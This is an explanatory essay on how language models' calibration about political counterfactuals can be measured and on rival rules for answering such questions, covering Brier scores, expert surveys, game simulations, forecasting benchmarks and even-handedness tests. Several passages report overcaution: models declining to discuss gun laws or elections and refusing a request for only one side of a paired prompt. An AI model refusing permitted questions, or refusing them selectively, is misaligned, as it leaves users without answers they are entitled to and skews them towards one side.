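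Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In an example from Lu (2025), *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, a 90% forecast of rain scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry.

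Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with how often its forecasts came true:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share that came true in group b − average confidence in group b|

where n_b is the number of forecasts in group b. Suppose a model makes 20 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
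|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 0 | 2.40 |

Its ECE is half of 0.20, or 0.10, and its Brier score is 4.90 / 20, or 0.245.

Thirteen of the 20 events happened. Someone who said 65% every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.228, beating the model on both measures without distinguishing between the events. If the model had said 70% instead of 90%, its Brier score would have been 0.225, slightly better than the constant guess. A score therefore means little until researchers compare it with the score from guessing the base rate, the share of such events that usually happen. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this comparison for 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

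The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an event's real chance is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. The second part comes from chance, and the forecaster cannot change it.

Both measures need an outcome, oᵢ, and a counterfactual about the stimulus has none. Researchers have to compare the model's probability with something else.

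| Substitute for the outcome | What it could be for the stimulus |
|---|---|
| A published causal estimate | Whether a study found that the law lowered unemployment |
| Experts' confidence ratings | How strong a review committee judged the evidence to be |
| Opinion on an expert panel | The share of economists who think the law lowered unemployment |
| A simulation | Unemployment in a game economy, played with and without extra spending |
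| A forecast of a real event | Whether unemployment will rise next year |
| The model's other answers | Its probability that the law did not lower unemployment |

Researchers can also check the ordinary factual claims in a reply. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split replies into single claims and estimated a confidence for each. With GPT-4o, their method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.006 on trivia questions but 0.412 on questions built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the contrast matters for politics, where a "what if" question often contains a false premise.

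### Published estimates and the errors in them

Yanjie He, and separately Donggyu Lee and colleagues, tested models on policy effects by scoring their answers against published results. If researchers also asked for a probability with each answer, they could calculate a Brier score and an expected calibration error (ECE). These would show whether a model's confidence matches how often it agrees with published research on average effects. They would not test its confidence about single events, and they would treat every published result as correct.

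Errors in the answer key can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose each policy either raised or lowered an outcome, and one published direction in ten is wrong. A model is right 80% of the time and says it is 80% sure. Its answer matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The model appears to be six points overconfident, although it is perfectly calibrated. This distortion grows with confidence. A model that gives answers with 95% confidence, and is right 95% of the time, would match the answer key only 86% of the time.

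The error rate in a real answer key is unknown, so the same result can support opposite conclusions. If e is the share of published directions that are wrong, then:

true accuracy = (match rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

The table applies this to a model that says 80% and matches the key 74% of the time.

| Published directions that are wrong | Model's true accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | Overconfident |
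| 10% | 80% | Well calibrated |
| 20% | 90% | Underconfident |

This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the key. They may well be related, because models learn from published papers. A model that repeated every published result would match the key 100% of the time while being right only 90% of the time, so its confidence would look better justified than it is. If a third answer is possible, such as "no significant change", the model and the key could both be wrong and still disagree, which would put the match rate between 72% and 74%.

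Researchers could reduce the problem by using only findings that several independent studies support. But those findings are probably less disputed than most, so a model could be well calibrated on them but not on the claims people argue about. Researchers could also report how their conclusion changes under different assumed error rates. Training a model to match the key is riskier, because the model in the example would learn to say 74% when it should say 80%.

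### Predicting experts' confidence ratings

Some expert bodies publish their confidence in each finding. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, ends many sentences in its reports with a label such as "medium confidence". Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, collected 8,094 of these sentences. They hid the labels on 300 and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high.

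| Who guessed | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Three college-educated people without climate expertise | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| A small language model trained on the other labelled sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

Most of the models chose labels that were too confident, especially for sentences that the scientists had rated low or medium.

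Lacombe and colleagues then varied how many tokens (word fragments) Gemini 2.5 Flash could use to reason before it answered. It got 41.7% of the climate labels right without reasoning, up to 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens, and 35.7% with 768 tokens. Overconfidence, measured by scoring the labels from 0 to 3, rose from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens.

A repeat of the test used 1,053 classifications from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which rates how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer. Accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason. Overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

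Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently makes calibration worse, but their results support only a weaker claim. They varied the amount of reasoning in only one model, and at the largest budget its accuracy on the climate labels returned to 41.7%. In Yanjie He's test, reasoning step by step made models much better at predicting the direction of a policy's effect. Both results could be right, because writing out reasons for a claim may help a model find the correct direction and also lead it to overestimate the strength of the evidence.

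Web search helped far more than reasoning did. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that models mostly lack the right evidence, but the IPCC's reports are online with the labels printed next to the sentences, so the models may have looked up the answers. That would spoil the result as a test of judgement, though looking up answers is still a good way to respond to a user. A model asked about stand-your-ground laws should look up RAND's rating of the evidence before guessing how strong the evidence is.

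Giving the correct label does not prove that a model is well calibrated, because the experts who assigned the label may be too confident or too cautious. Lacombe and colleagues call the labels a moving target, since scientists revise them as evidence arrives. The IPCC's labels also combine the quality and quantity of evidence with how far scientists agree about it, so "medium confidence" could describe a few studies that everyone reads the same way or a large body of research that scientists dispute.

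### Uncertainty and disagreement on expert panels

Surveys of experts measure agreement more directly. In 2012 the University of Chicago asked about 40 leading economists whether US unemployment at the end of 2010 was lower than it would have been without the stimulus. About 80% agreed, and very few disagreed. This is a rare case of researchers surveying experts about the exact counterfactual in dispute.

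A model's confidence should bear some relation to the share of experts who agree, but that share is not a probability. If 40 economists were each only 65% sure that a law had lowered unemployment, all 40 might still tick "agree". A model that claimed to be 100% sure would be far more confident than any of them. The Chicago survey partly deals with this by also asking economists to rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

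The share also depends on who is on the panel. Of the 173 gun policy experts in the survey by Smart and colleagues, 147 favoured restrictive laws. A model that set its confidence by the share of experts who held a view would be about 85% confident in whatever that group believed, and less confident if more experts from the other group had replied.

An evenly split panel is especially easy to misread. Imagine three panels of 40 experts, each giving a probability that a policy reduced crime. Write pᵢ for expert i's probability and p̄ for the panel's average. The panel's total uncertainty then has two parts:

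p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) shows how unsure the individual experts are, and the variance shows how much they disagree with each other.

| Panel | Average | Experts' own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 say 95% and 20 say 5% | 50% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |
| 20 say 70% and 20 say 30% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| All 40 say 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

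Suppose 20 experts on a panel put the probability of a claim at 95% and the other 20 put it at 5%, while all 40 experts on a second panel say 50%. A model that copied the average would say 50% for both panels and get the same Brier score of 0.25, but it should describe the panels differently. It would be false to say that the experts on the first panel are unsure. Half of them are badly wrong, and a user needs to know which assumption divides them, because settling it could move the estimate close to 5% or 95%. For the second panel, there may be no rival theories to explain, only a lack of good studies.

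If a panel of experts is split but one camp relies on better studies, a model can move from 50% towards that camp's view and still report that many experts disagree. RAND's review, for example, gives a model a reason to lean towards one camp on stand-your-ground laws.

### Simulations that researchers can rerun

Researchers can replay a computer game as often as they like, unlike history. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, used this idea in a programme on counterfactual judgement. According to its *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, little research had examined which methods produce accurate answers about what would have happened. Analysts were drawing lessons from past failures without knowing whether those lessons were right.

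IARPA's FOCUS program gave hundreds of people a report on one run of a simulation and asked what would have happened if something had been different. The researchers reran the simulation many times with and without the change to find its average effect. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes four simulations: the strategy game Civilization V, a chess game, a world of competing species and an invented pandemic.

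In one Civilization game, the Inca had become the strongest power by turn 500. Participants had to predict how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. Ezra Karger, one of the participants, began with a base rate. His team had run 50 practice games with six players each, so before considering the river, he could see how 300 civilizations had usually fared.

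Four teams took part in the first round:

| Team | Score compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments | 0.60 standard deviations better |
| Members of the public, screened by Raytheon BBN and given a structured process | 0.37 standard deviations better |
| Charles River Analytics | About the same |
| Students of intelligence analysis | (control group) |

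The superforecasters won every round of three simulations and three of the five rounds of Civilization. The pandemic was the hardest to predict. Epidemiologists who had volunteered to advise the superforecasters made their own predictions. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, who worked with the winning team, told Quartz that these predictions were "way off".

These figures show that some people are better than others at judging counterfactuals, and Raytheon's result suggests that a good process may help ordinary people. The figures do not show how well calibrated anyone was, because they only compare the teams with each other. Quartz reported them before the researchers had published anything, and IARPA claims in its summary that FOCUS improved analysts' work but gives no numbers.

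Karger later helped build a similar test for language models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. Models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast what would happen between turns 90 and 270. In some cases, the researchers copied the saved game, made one change and played on. For example, they switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold.

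All nine models in the detailed comparison forecast the altered games better when they were told about the change than when they were not. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score stayed almost the same when the researchers gave it a condition that changed nothing, so conditional wording alone does not explain the improvement.

The models' probabilities were still poor. Their average Brier scores in the unaltered games ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The average worsened from 0.205 for turn 90 to 0.264 for turn 270, which supports historians' preference for short time horizons. Models also underestimated disasters. They named an amount of gold that they thought a treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below, but in the most distant forecasts about half of the treasuries did. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which uses the same game, points out that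 a model can do well by extending past trends and then fail when a war or conquest breaks them.

Simulations can also remove some of the luck from scoring. If peace followed in 70 of 100 reruns, researchers could compare a model's answer with 70% rather than with a single outcome. An answer of 70% would then score 0. Against a single rerun, it would score 0.09 if peace followed and 0.49 if war did. Lee, Merrill and Karger propose adding this comparison to their test.

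FOCUS is closer to a political counterfactual because its participants knew how the original game had ended. That knowledge can help, by showing how strong the Inca were, but it can also cause hindsight bias. ForecastBench-Sim hides everything after turn 60, so it tests predictions about the effects of a change and cannot detect hindsight bias.

Neither test shows that skill in a game carries over to politics. Freeciv has fixed rules, and its computer players don't adapt as people do. The rankings of 30 models in the game correlated only moderately (0.43) with their rankings on real events. Don Moore, a psychologist who studies overconfidence, told Quartz that people who overcome it in one area may remain overconfident in another.

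### Forecasts of real events

Researchers can test calibration on forecasts of elections, wars and prices by waiting for the outcomes. Models have improved quickly at these forecasts. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

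The forecasting site Metaculus runs a separate contest between a team of AI bots and a team of its best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bots' scores against the humans, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
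| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten humans still beat every individual bot. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots were now close to human performance, though he had thought a year earlier that they were not.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but some of its objections are reasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to adjust statistically for the different questions that AI systems have answered since. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. The Metaculus contest avoids the problem of old forecasts because humans and bots answer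 the same new questions each season. It too shows almost no gap between them.

Good Judgment's complaint about copying matters more for counterfactuals. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and some AI systems see the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, and found none that reliably beat the price. A model can get an excellent Brier score by repeating a good price. No market has priced unemployment without the stimulus, so copying would not help a model estimate it.

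Forecasters can also correct a model's probabilities afterwards. If its 90% forecasts have come true only 80% of the time, forecasters can lower similar ones in future. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one such method, Platt scaling, improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The method has to learn the correction from past outcomes. A developer could apply a correction learned from forecasts to counterfactuals, but could not check whether the correction improved them.

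Conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election, come closer to the problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions and lists conditional ones as a remaining challenge. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score the forecast. Even if they win and the market crashes, a recession that began before the election might have caused both.

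Lee, Merrill and Karger write P(Y | X) for the chance of Y in cases where X happens, and P(Y | do(X)) for the chance of Y if somebody makes X happen. Governments tend to pass stimulus laws during recessions, so unemployment is often high when there is a stimulus law. That makes P(high unemployment | stimulus) large even if P(high unemployment | do(stimulus)) is smaller than P(high unemployment | do(no stimulus)). A model could be well calibrated about the first probability and still be badly wrong about what the law did.

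### Checking whether a model's answers fit together

Coherence checks don't require knowing the outcome. One checks whether a model's probabilities that Gore would and would not have invaded Iraq add up to 100%. Another checks that the model never gives a specific claim a higher probability than a general claim that follows from it. For example, a model that gives a 60% chance that the stimulus cut unemployment by at least one point should give at least a 60% chance that it cut unemployment at all.

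Correcting an incoherent pair of probabilities improves their total Brier score, even when nobody knows which claim is true. Suppose a model gives 70% to "unemployment would have been higher without the law" and 45% to "it would not have been higher", which add up to 115%. Subtracting 7.5 points from each gives 62.5% and 37.5%.

| If the truth is | Squared errors before | Squared errors after |
|---|---|---|
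| Higher | 0.09 + 0.2025 = 0.2925 | 0.1406 + 0.1406 = 0.2812 |
| Not higher | 0.49 + 0.3025 = 0.7925 | 0.3906 + 0.3906 = 0.7812 |

The total falls in both cases, but the gain is small, and coherent answers can still be useless. A model that assigns 50% to every claim and 50% to its denial passes the test perfectly, as does one that assigns 99% to a false claim and 1% to its denial.

Changes in wording reveal another kind of inconsistency. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gave models short descriptions of everyday scenes and asked how likely a further statement was. The models answered again after reading a new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people have umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should lower that probability. Jhang introduced the new sentence either as something the model had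 learned or with the words "Someone said that".

In all 15 combinations of model and way of running it, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. In 13 of them, the probabilities moved less when the information was attributed to "someone". For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average movement fell from 25.3 points to 19.9. Giving less weight to hearsay is sensible, and Jhang makes no claim about how large the change should have been. But GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities also moved in the wrong direction slightly more often, in 11.7% of cases instead of 9.2%, which is harder to explain as caution.

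When Jhang asked models for a single probability, they often gave extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more). Asking for five estimates and taking a weighted average made extreme answers rarer in every set-up. Their share fell from 25.2% to 14.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 42.0% to 4.9% for OLMo-2, a much smaller model.

Less extreme answers may look better calibrated, but OLMo-2 also responded much less to the new information, with its average movement falling from 20.0 points to 6.3. GPT-6.1 Sol's average movement fell by only 2.5 points. Jhang's scenes have no known probabilities, so the experiment cannot show which way of asking gives better answers. The same is true of political counterfactuals, where a model may give one probability when asked directly and another when asked for five estimates.

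A model can at least stop irrelevant wording from changing its answer. One user might write "the stimulus failed" and another "some people say the stimulus failed", but neither phrasing adds evidence about unemployment in 2010. Before replying, the model could restate the claim neutrally and estimate the probability that the restated claim is true. Both users should then get the same estimate.

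## Declining, balancing or estimating: rival rules for the answer

A language model that has an estimate and a level of confidence must still decide whether to share them. Suppose a user asks whether Florida would have had fewer killings without its 2005 stand-your-ground law. David Humphreys and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the law raised the state's monthly homicide rate by about 24%, and found no similar rise in four comparison states. RAND's review of research on many states also links such laws to more firearm violence, while experts who favour permissive gun laws tend to expect the opposite. The model could follow any of four rules.

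| Rule | Reply |
|---|---|
| Decline to judge | "Nobody can know how many killings there would have been without the law, so I won't take a position." |
| Present each side | "Critics say the law encouraged people to shoot when they could have walked away. Supporters say it deterred attackers." |
| Report what experts think | "RAND's reviewers find that such laws increase firearm violence. Experts who favour permissive gun laws tend to disagree." |
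| Give an estimate | "Probably yes. I'd put the chance at about 85%, though I'm much less sure how many fewer." |

None of these replies contains a false statement, but they would leave the user with quite different beliefs.

### Declining to judge

The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler made a case for declining in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), which criticised journalists who rate politicians' statements as true or false. One complaint was that fact-checkers rule on causal claims. To rate "the law raised killings", a journalist would have to know what would have happened without the law, and social scientists with far more data often can't agree about that. A rating of "false" may present one side of an unresolved dispute as a fact. Uscinski and Butler also objected to ratings of predictions, for a similar reason.

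Michelle Amazeen, who studies political communication, replied in 2015 that Uscinski and Butler had exaggerated the problems with fact-checking, noting that different fact-checkers usually reach the same verdict on the same claim. Uscinski answered that agreement does not show accuracy, because fact-checkers could all make the same mistake. In 2018 Chloe Lim compared two leading American fact-checkers and found that they agreed well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in between. Causal claims about policy often fall in between, so Amazeen's evidence is weakest for them.

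Uscinski and Butler's argument is stronger against definite verdicts than against statements of probability. Nobody can verify that Florida would have had fewer killings, but a model can answer that it probably would have and give reasons. If we had to stay silent about outcomes we can't observe, a doctor could never tell a family that a heavy smoker would probably have lived longer without cigarettes.

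At worst, declining lets users keep whatever belief they arrived with, even when good evidence contradicts it. Google accepted some of this risk in 2024, when it blocked its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections. OpenAI has moved the other way. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, an earlier version of the company's rules for its models described refusing to discuss a topic as a form of agenda.

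Sometimes the evidence can't support an answer, as with a stimulus several times larger than any in the data. A model should then decline to give a number and explain why. It can test whether uncertainty is its reason for declining by considering whether it would answer an equally uncertain nonpolitical question. If it would estimate whether a football team would have won with a different goalkeeper but won't discuss a gun law, it is avoiding controversy.

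### Presenting each side

A chatbot talks to millions of people, so its opinions could have far more influence than one person's. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, gives this as a reason for Claude to be careful about nudging people towards its own views. Presenting each side leaves the conclusion to the user. It also works well for disputes about values, such as whether a right to self-defence is worth some additional deaths, because no study could settle them.

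In disputes about effects, the danger is false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied coverage of climate change in four American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation explained all of it, though scientists overwhelmingly held the first. Emily Maitlis, a former BBC presenter, said that before the Brexit referendum the programme would feature one economist from each side, even though producers might need five minutes to find 60 who feared Brexit and five hours to find one who supported it.

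Stating how many experts hold each view may not solve the problem. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those participants were worse at distinguishing statements on which the economists largely agreed from those on which they were split, even though everyone had seen the same numbers.

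The Brier score, which measures the squared error of forecasts, can show how much false balance misleads a user. Suppose the evidence supports an 85% chance that the Florida law raised killings, and a user takes two equal paragraphs to mean 50%. The user's expected score is then 0.25, almost double the 0.1275 expected for somebody who believes 85%.

A model that wants to balance only the open questions has to decide which ones are open. Philosophers of education have argued about this because teachers face the same choice. On one view, a question is open if many people disagree about it, but then any group could keep a question open by continuing to argue, whatever researchers found. Michael Hand defended a better test in 2008, under which a question is open only if more than one answer is reasonable given the evidence. But a model can't apply this test without first weighing the evidence,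 which the rule of balance was supposed to make unnecessary.

A disputed question can also be partly settled. Economists disagree much more about how much Brexit cost than about whether it made Britain poorer. A model can fairly present rival views about the size of the loss, but giving equal space to the view that Britain gained would be false balance.

### Reporting what experts think

Wikipedia's neutrality policy is a version of this rule. Editors must cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. A model that does the same relies less on leanings from its training, and users can check its answer against the review or survey it cites.

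The answer can depend on which experts are consulted, though. Most of the gun policy experts whom Smart and colleagues surveyed, for example, favoured restrictive laws. Experts have also often studied a slightly different question from the user's, such as a law's average effect when the user asks about one victim. For many questions about leaders and wars, nobody has surveyed the experts.

Expert majorities can also be wrong, and when the claim is about a counterfactual, it may be hard to tell afterwards whether they were. In March 1981, 364 economists warned in a letter to *The Times* that the British government's policies would deepen the recession. Output began to recover that year, and Margaret Thatcher's supporters still cite the letter as an embarrassment for the profession. But unemployment kept rising for several years, and the economists' defenders argue that the recovery would have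 been stronger under other policies.

### Giving an estimate

An estimate answers the question the user asked. It is also easier to challenge than a list of viewpoints, because a user who thinks 85% is too high can ask what that figure is based on. Philip Tetlock has long argued for numerical forecasts because nobody can hold a forecaster to a word like "might". Developers can also check a model's estimates on similar questions where researchers have published results.

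A model may turn a political leaning into a number that looks calculated. Most of the models that Lee and colleagues tested were more accurate when the evidence favoured government intervention than when it favoured free markets. A columnist with the same leaning has rivals who lean other ways, but a popular model may give the same mistaken estimate to millions of people. The model should therefore name the evidence behind its number. For Florida, it could explain that the main estimate compares the state with four others, and that studies of other states broadly agree. If it can't name any evidence, it should give a wide range or no number.

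A model can also combine the rules. It could answer the Florida question with "Probably yes", give its estimate and the main study, and mention that some experts expect these laws to deter violence. It could then present each side's view of whether the right to stand your ground is worth the likely harm, which is the only part of the answer that calls for balance without a verdict.

### What developers and the US government ask for

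The documents that developers publish on how their models should behave combine several of these rules. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". They also ask it to have calibrated uncertainty, even when that puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. They call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice", which breaches Anthropic's standard of honesty.

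These instructions are compatible, because a model can describe two views and add that one has much better evidence. But they leave much undecided for counterfactuals. They do not define how much agreement makes a consensus. About 80% of the economists on the Chicago panel agreed that the stimulus had lowered unemployment, which a model could reasonably treat as a consensus or not. Claude should also generally not volunteer political opinions, and it is unclear whether "unemployment would have been higher without the law" is an opinion or a finding. Companies that build products on Claude can turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives, for example to let students practise debating.

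OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

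Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the older version's objective point of view as a rule that users could override, and expressing uncertainty as only a guideline, a weak default that can give way to context. That ordering is risky for counterfactuals, where an answer that omits its uncertainty is usually misleading.

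Earlier versions of the Spec also ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking is sensible for a question with a checkable answer, such as the name of a capital city. But nobody can find out whether a hedged answer about a counterfactual was right, so we can't use the ranking to judge whether the model should have given that answer or declined to answer.

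The US government has its own rules for the models it buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025; memorandum M-26-04) tells federal agencies how to carry out an executive order on "woke AI". New contracts must require models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. To count as truthful, a model must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The rules do not apply to national security systems, and they expire after two years unless the government extends them.

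Because information about a counterfactual is always incomplete, the memorandum, read literally, requires models to acknowledge uncertainty in every answer about a policy's effect. It does not distinguish a 95% chance from a 55% chance, or settle whether an estimate that happens to help one party is a "partisan" judgement. Agencies can end a contract if a company refuses to correct violations, so a cautious company might prefer vague answers. But it would have a good defence for a well-supported estimate, since the memorandum also requires models to prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry.

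### Testing even-handedness with paired prompts

Even-handedness means treating requests from opposing political sides with equal accuracy, depth and willingness. Researchers often test it with paired prompts, two requests that differ only in their political direction. For example, one prompt might ask why the Democrats' approach to health care is better, and the other why the Republicans' is. M-26-04 mentions prompt pairs as one kind of test that agencies can ask companies about.

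Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model compared the two replies in each pair for depth, quality and willingness to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Two equally one-sided essays can count as even-handed under this measure. Anthropic also measured how often replies acknowledged opposing arguments, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in only 46% of them.

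OpenAI's political bias evaluation, from October 2025, used about 500 questions on 100 topics. It asked about each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative wording. A grader model looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are relevant
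- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so that figure understates how common bias is among political replies. Zu found that 3.9% of conversations were political. If the same share of replies were political, at most about one political reply in 390 would show signs of bias, which is still low. But a grader might mistake an estimate such as "the law probably raised killings" for a personal opinion, which is the third fault.

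Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, applied paired prompts to international conflicts. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country breaks international law, then swapped the aggressor and the victim without changing anything else. Models had to classify the crime, rate its severity and defend each side. A judge model scored each pair from 0 to 3 on five kinds of difference:

- loaded or neutral wording
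- how serious the harm seems
- depth of argument
- use of legal standards
- who gets the blame

The total could range from 0 (no difference) to 15. Abboud and colleagues tested seven open models on 5,600 pairs in total. For countries in conflict or political tension, average scores ranged from 2.87 for GPT-OSS-120B to 4.96 for Qwen3.5-122B. All seven models scored between 0.50 and 2.11 points higher on these pairs than on pairs of fictional or uncontested countries. That comparison matters because two long replies always differ somewhat. Rewording a prompt's first sentence also changed the replies considerably, though swapping the countries changed them more.

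For some models, much of the unevenness arose because they refused the task, or rejected the scenario as untrue, for only one of the two countries. A rule of declining can therefore favour one side if the model applies it selectively.

In the Poli-Bias test, the facts in each pair are identical, so the two legal analyses should be the same. Tests about domestic policy usually lack this advantage. A question about whether tax cuts raise wages and one about whether public spending creates jobs may deserve different answers, because the evidence on each is different.

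### Neutrality as approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality by how much each side of an issue approves of a reply. They first discard any reply if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. The remaining replies form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral reply is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

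Here is how the calculation might go for four replies about the Florida law, with invented scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Supporters of the law | Opponents of the law | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It raised killings" | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| "It deterred attackers" | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| A refusal | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

The definition rules out the refusal because both sides prefer the balanced reply, which then wins with a gap of 0.02. This is a strength, since a model can't count as neutral by displeasing everyone equally.

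Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 divisive American issues, such as abortion and immigration. They took 200 questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted. Each question got eight replies: one from each of five leading models, plus a "for" reply, an "against" reply and a balanced reply, all three written by GPT-5.4. The balanced reply had a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Then 7,434 Americans gave their own positions and rated the replies without knowing which model had written them.

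At least one reply on each of the 20 issues won high approval from both sides. The balanced reply most often met the researchers' definition of neutral. Its approval differed between the sides by less than five percentage points on average, and was less than ten points below that of replies that took the participant's own side. Liberals on average approved more than conservatives did of the normal replies from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, but not of Grok's. Participants approved less of replies to slanted questions than of replies to neutral ones.

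These results are encouraging for disputes about values, which Stray and colleagues deliberately chose to study. They asked about support for carbon taxes, for instance, rather than whether the climate is changing. But the calculation doesn't depend on what a policy did, so the same balanced reply could still win even if Humphreys and colleagues had found that the Florida law cut killings by a quarter.

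Asking participants to rate accuracy would probably not fix this. In the study, ratings of approval, bias, fairness and inclusion all moved closely together, and Stray and colleagues cite research on news in which accuracy ratings followed the same pattern. Accuracy ratings may therefore mostly reflect whether people approve of a reply.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also train models on paired prompts. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for bias that is hard to notice in a single reply. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique with more qualifications.

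Phan and colleagues use two scores. Sentiment Consistency measures whether the two replies in a pair have similar tone and framing, and Helpfulness Consistency measures whether replies engage with the request. They need both because a model could do well on the first by hedging everything, or on the second by enthusiastically arguing whatever it is told.

During training, a judge model compared each reply with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer on the same topic. It scored the reply from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and a score of 3 earned the highest reward. The judge also rated helpfulness, and the two ratings were combined as follows:

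reward = reward for balance × reward for helpfulness

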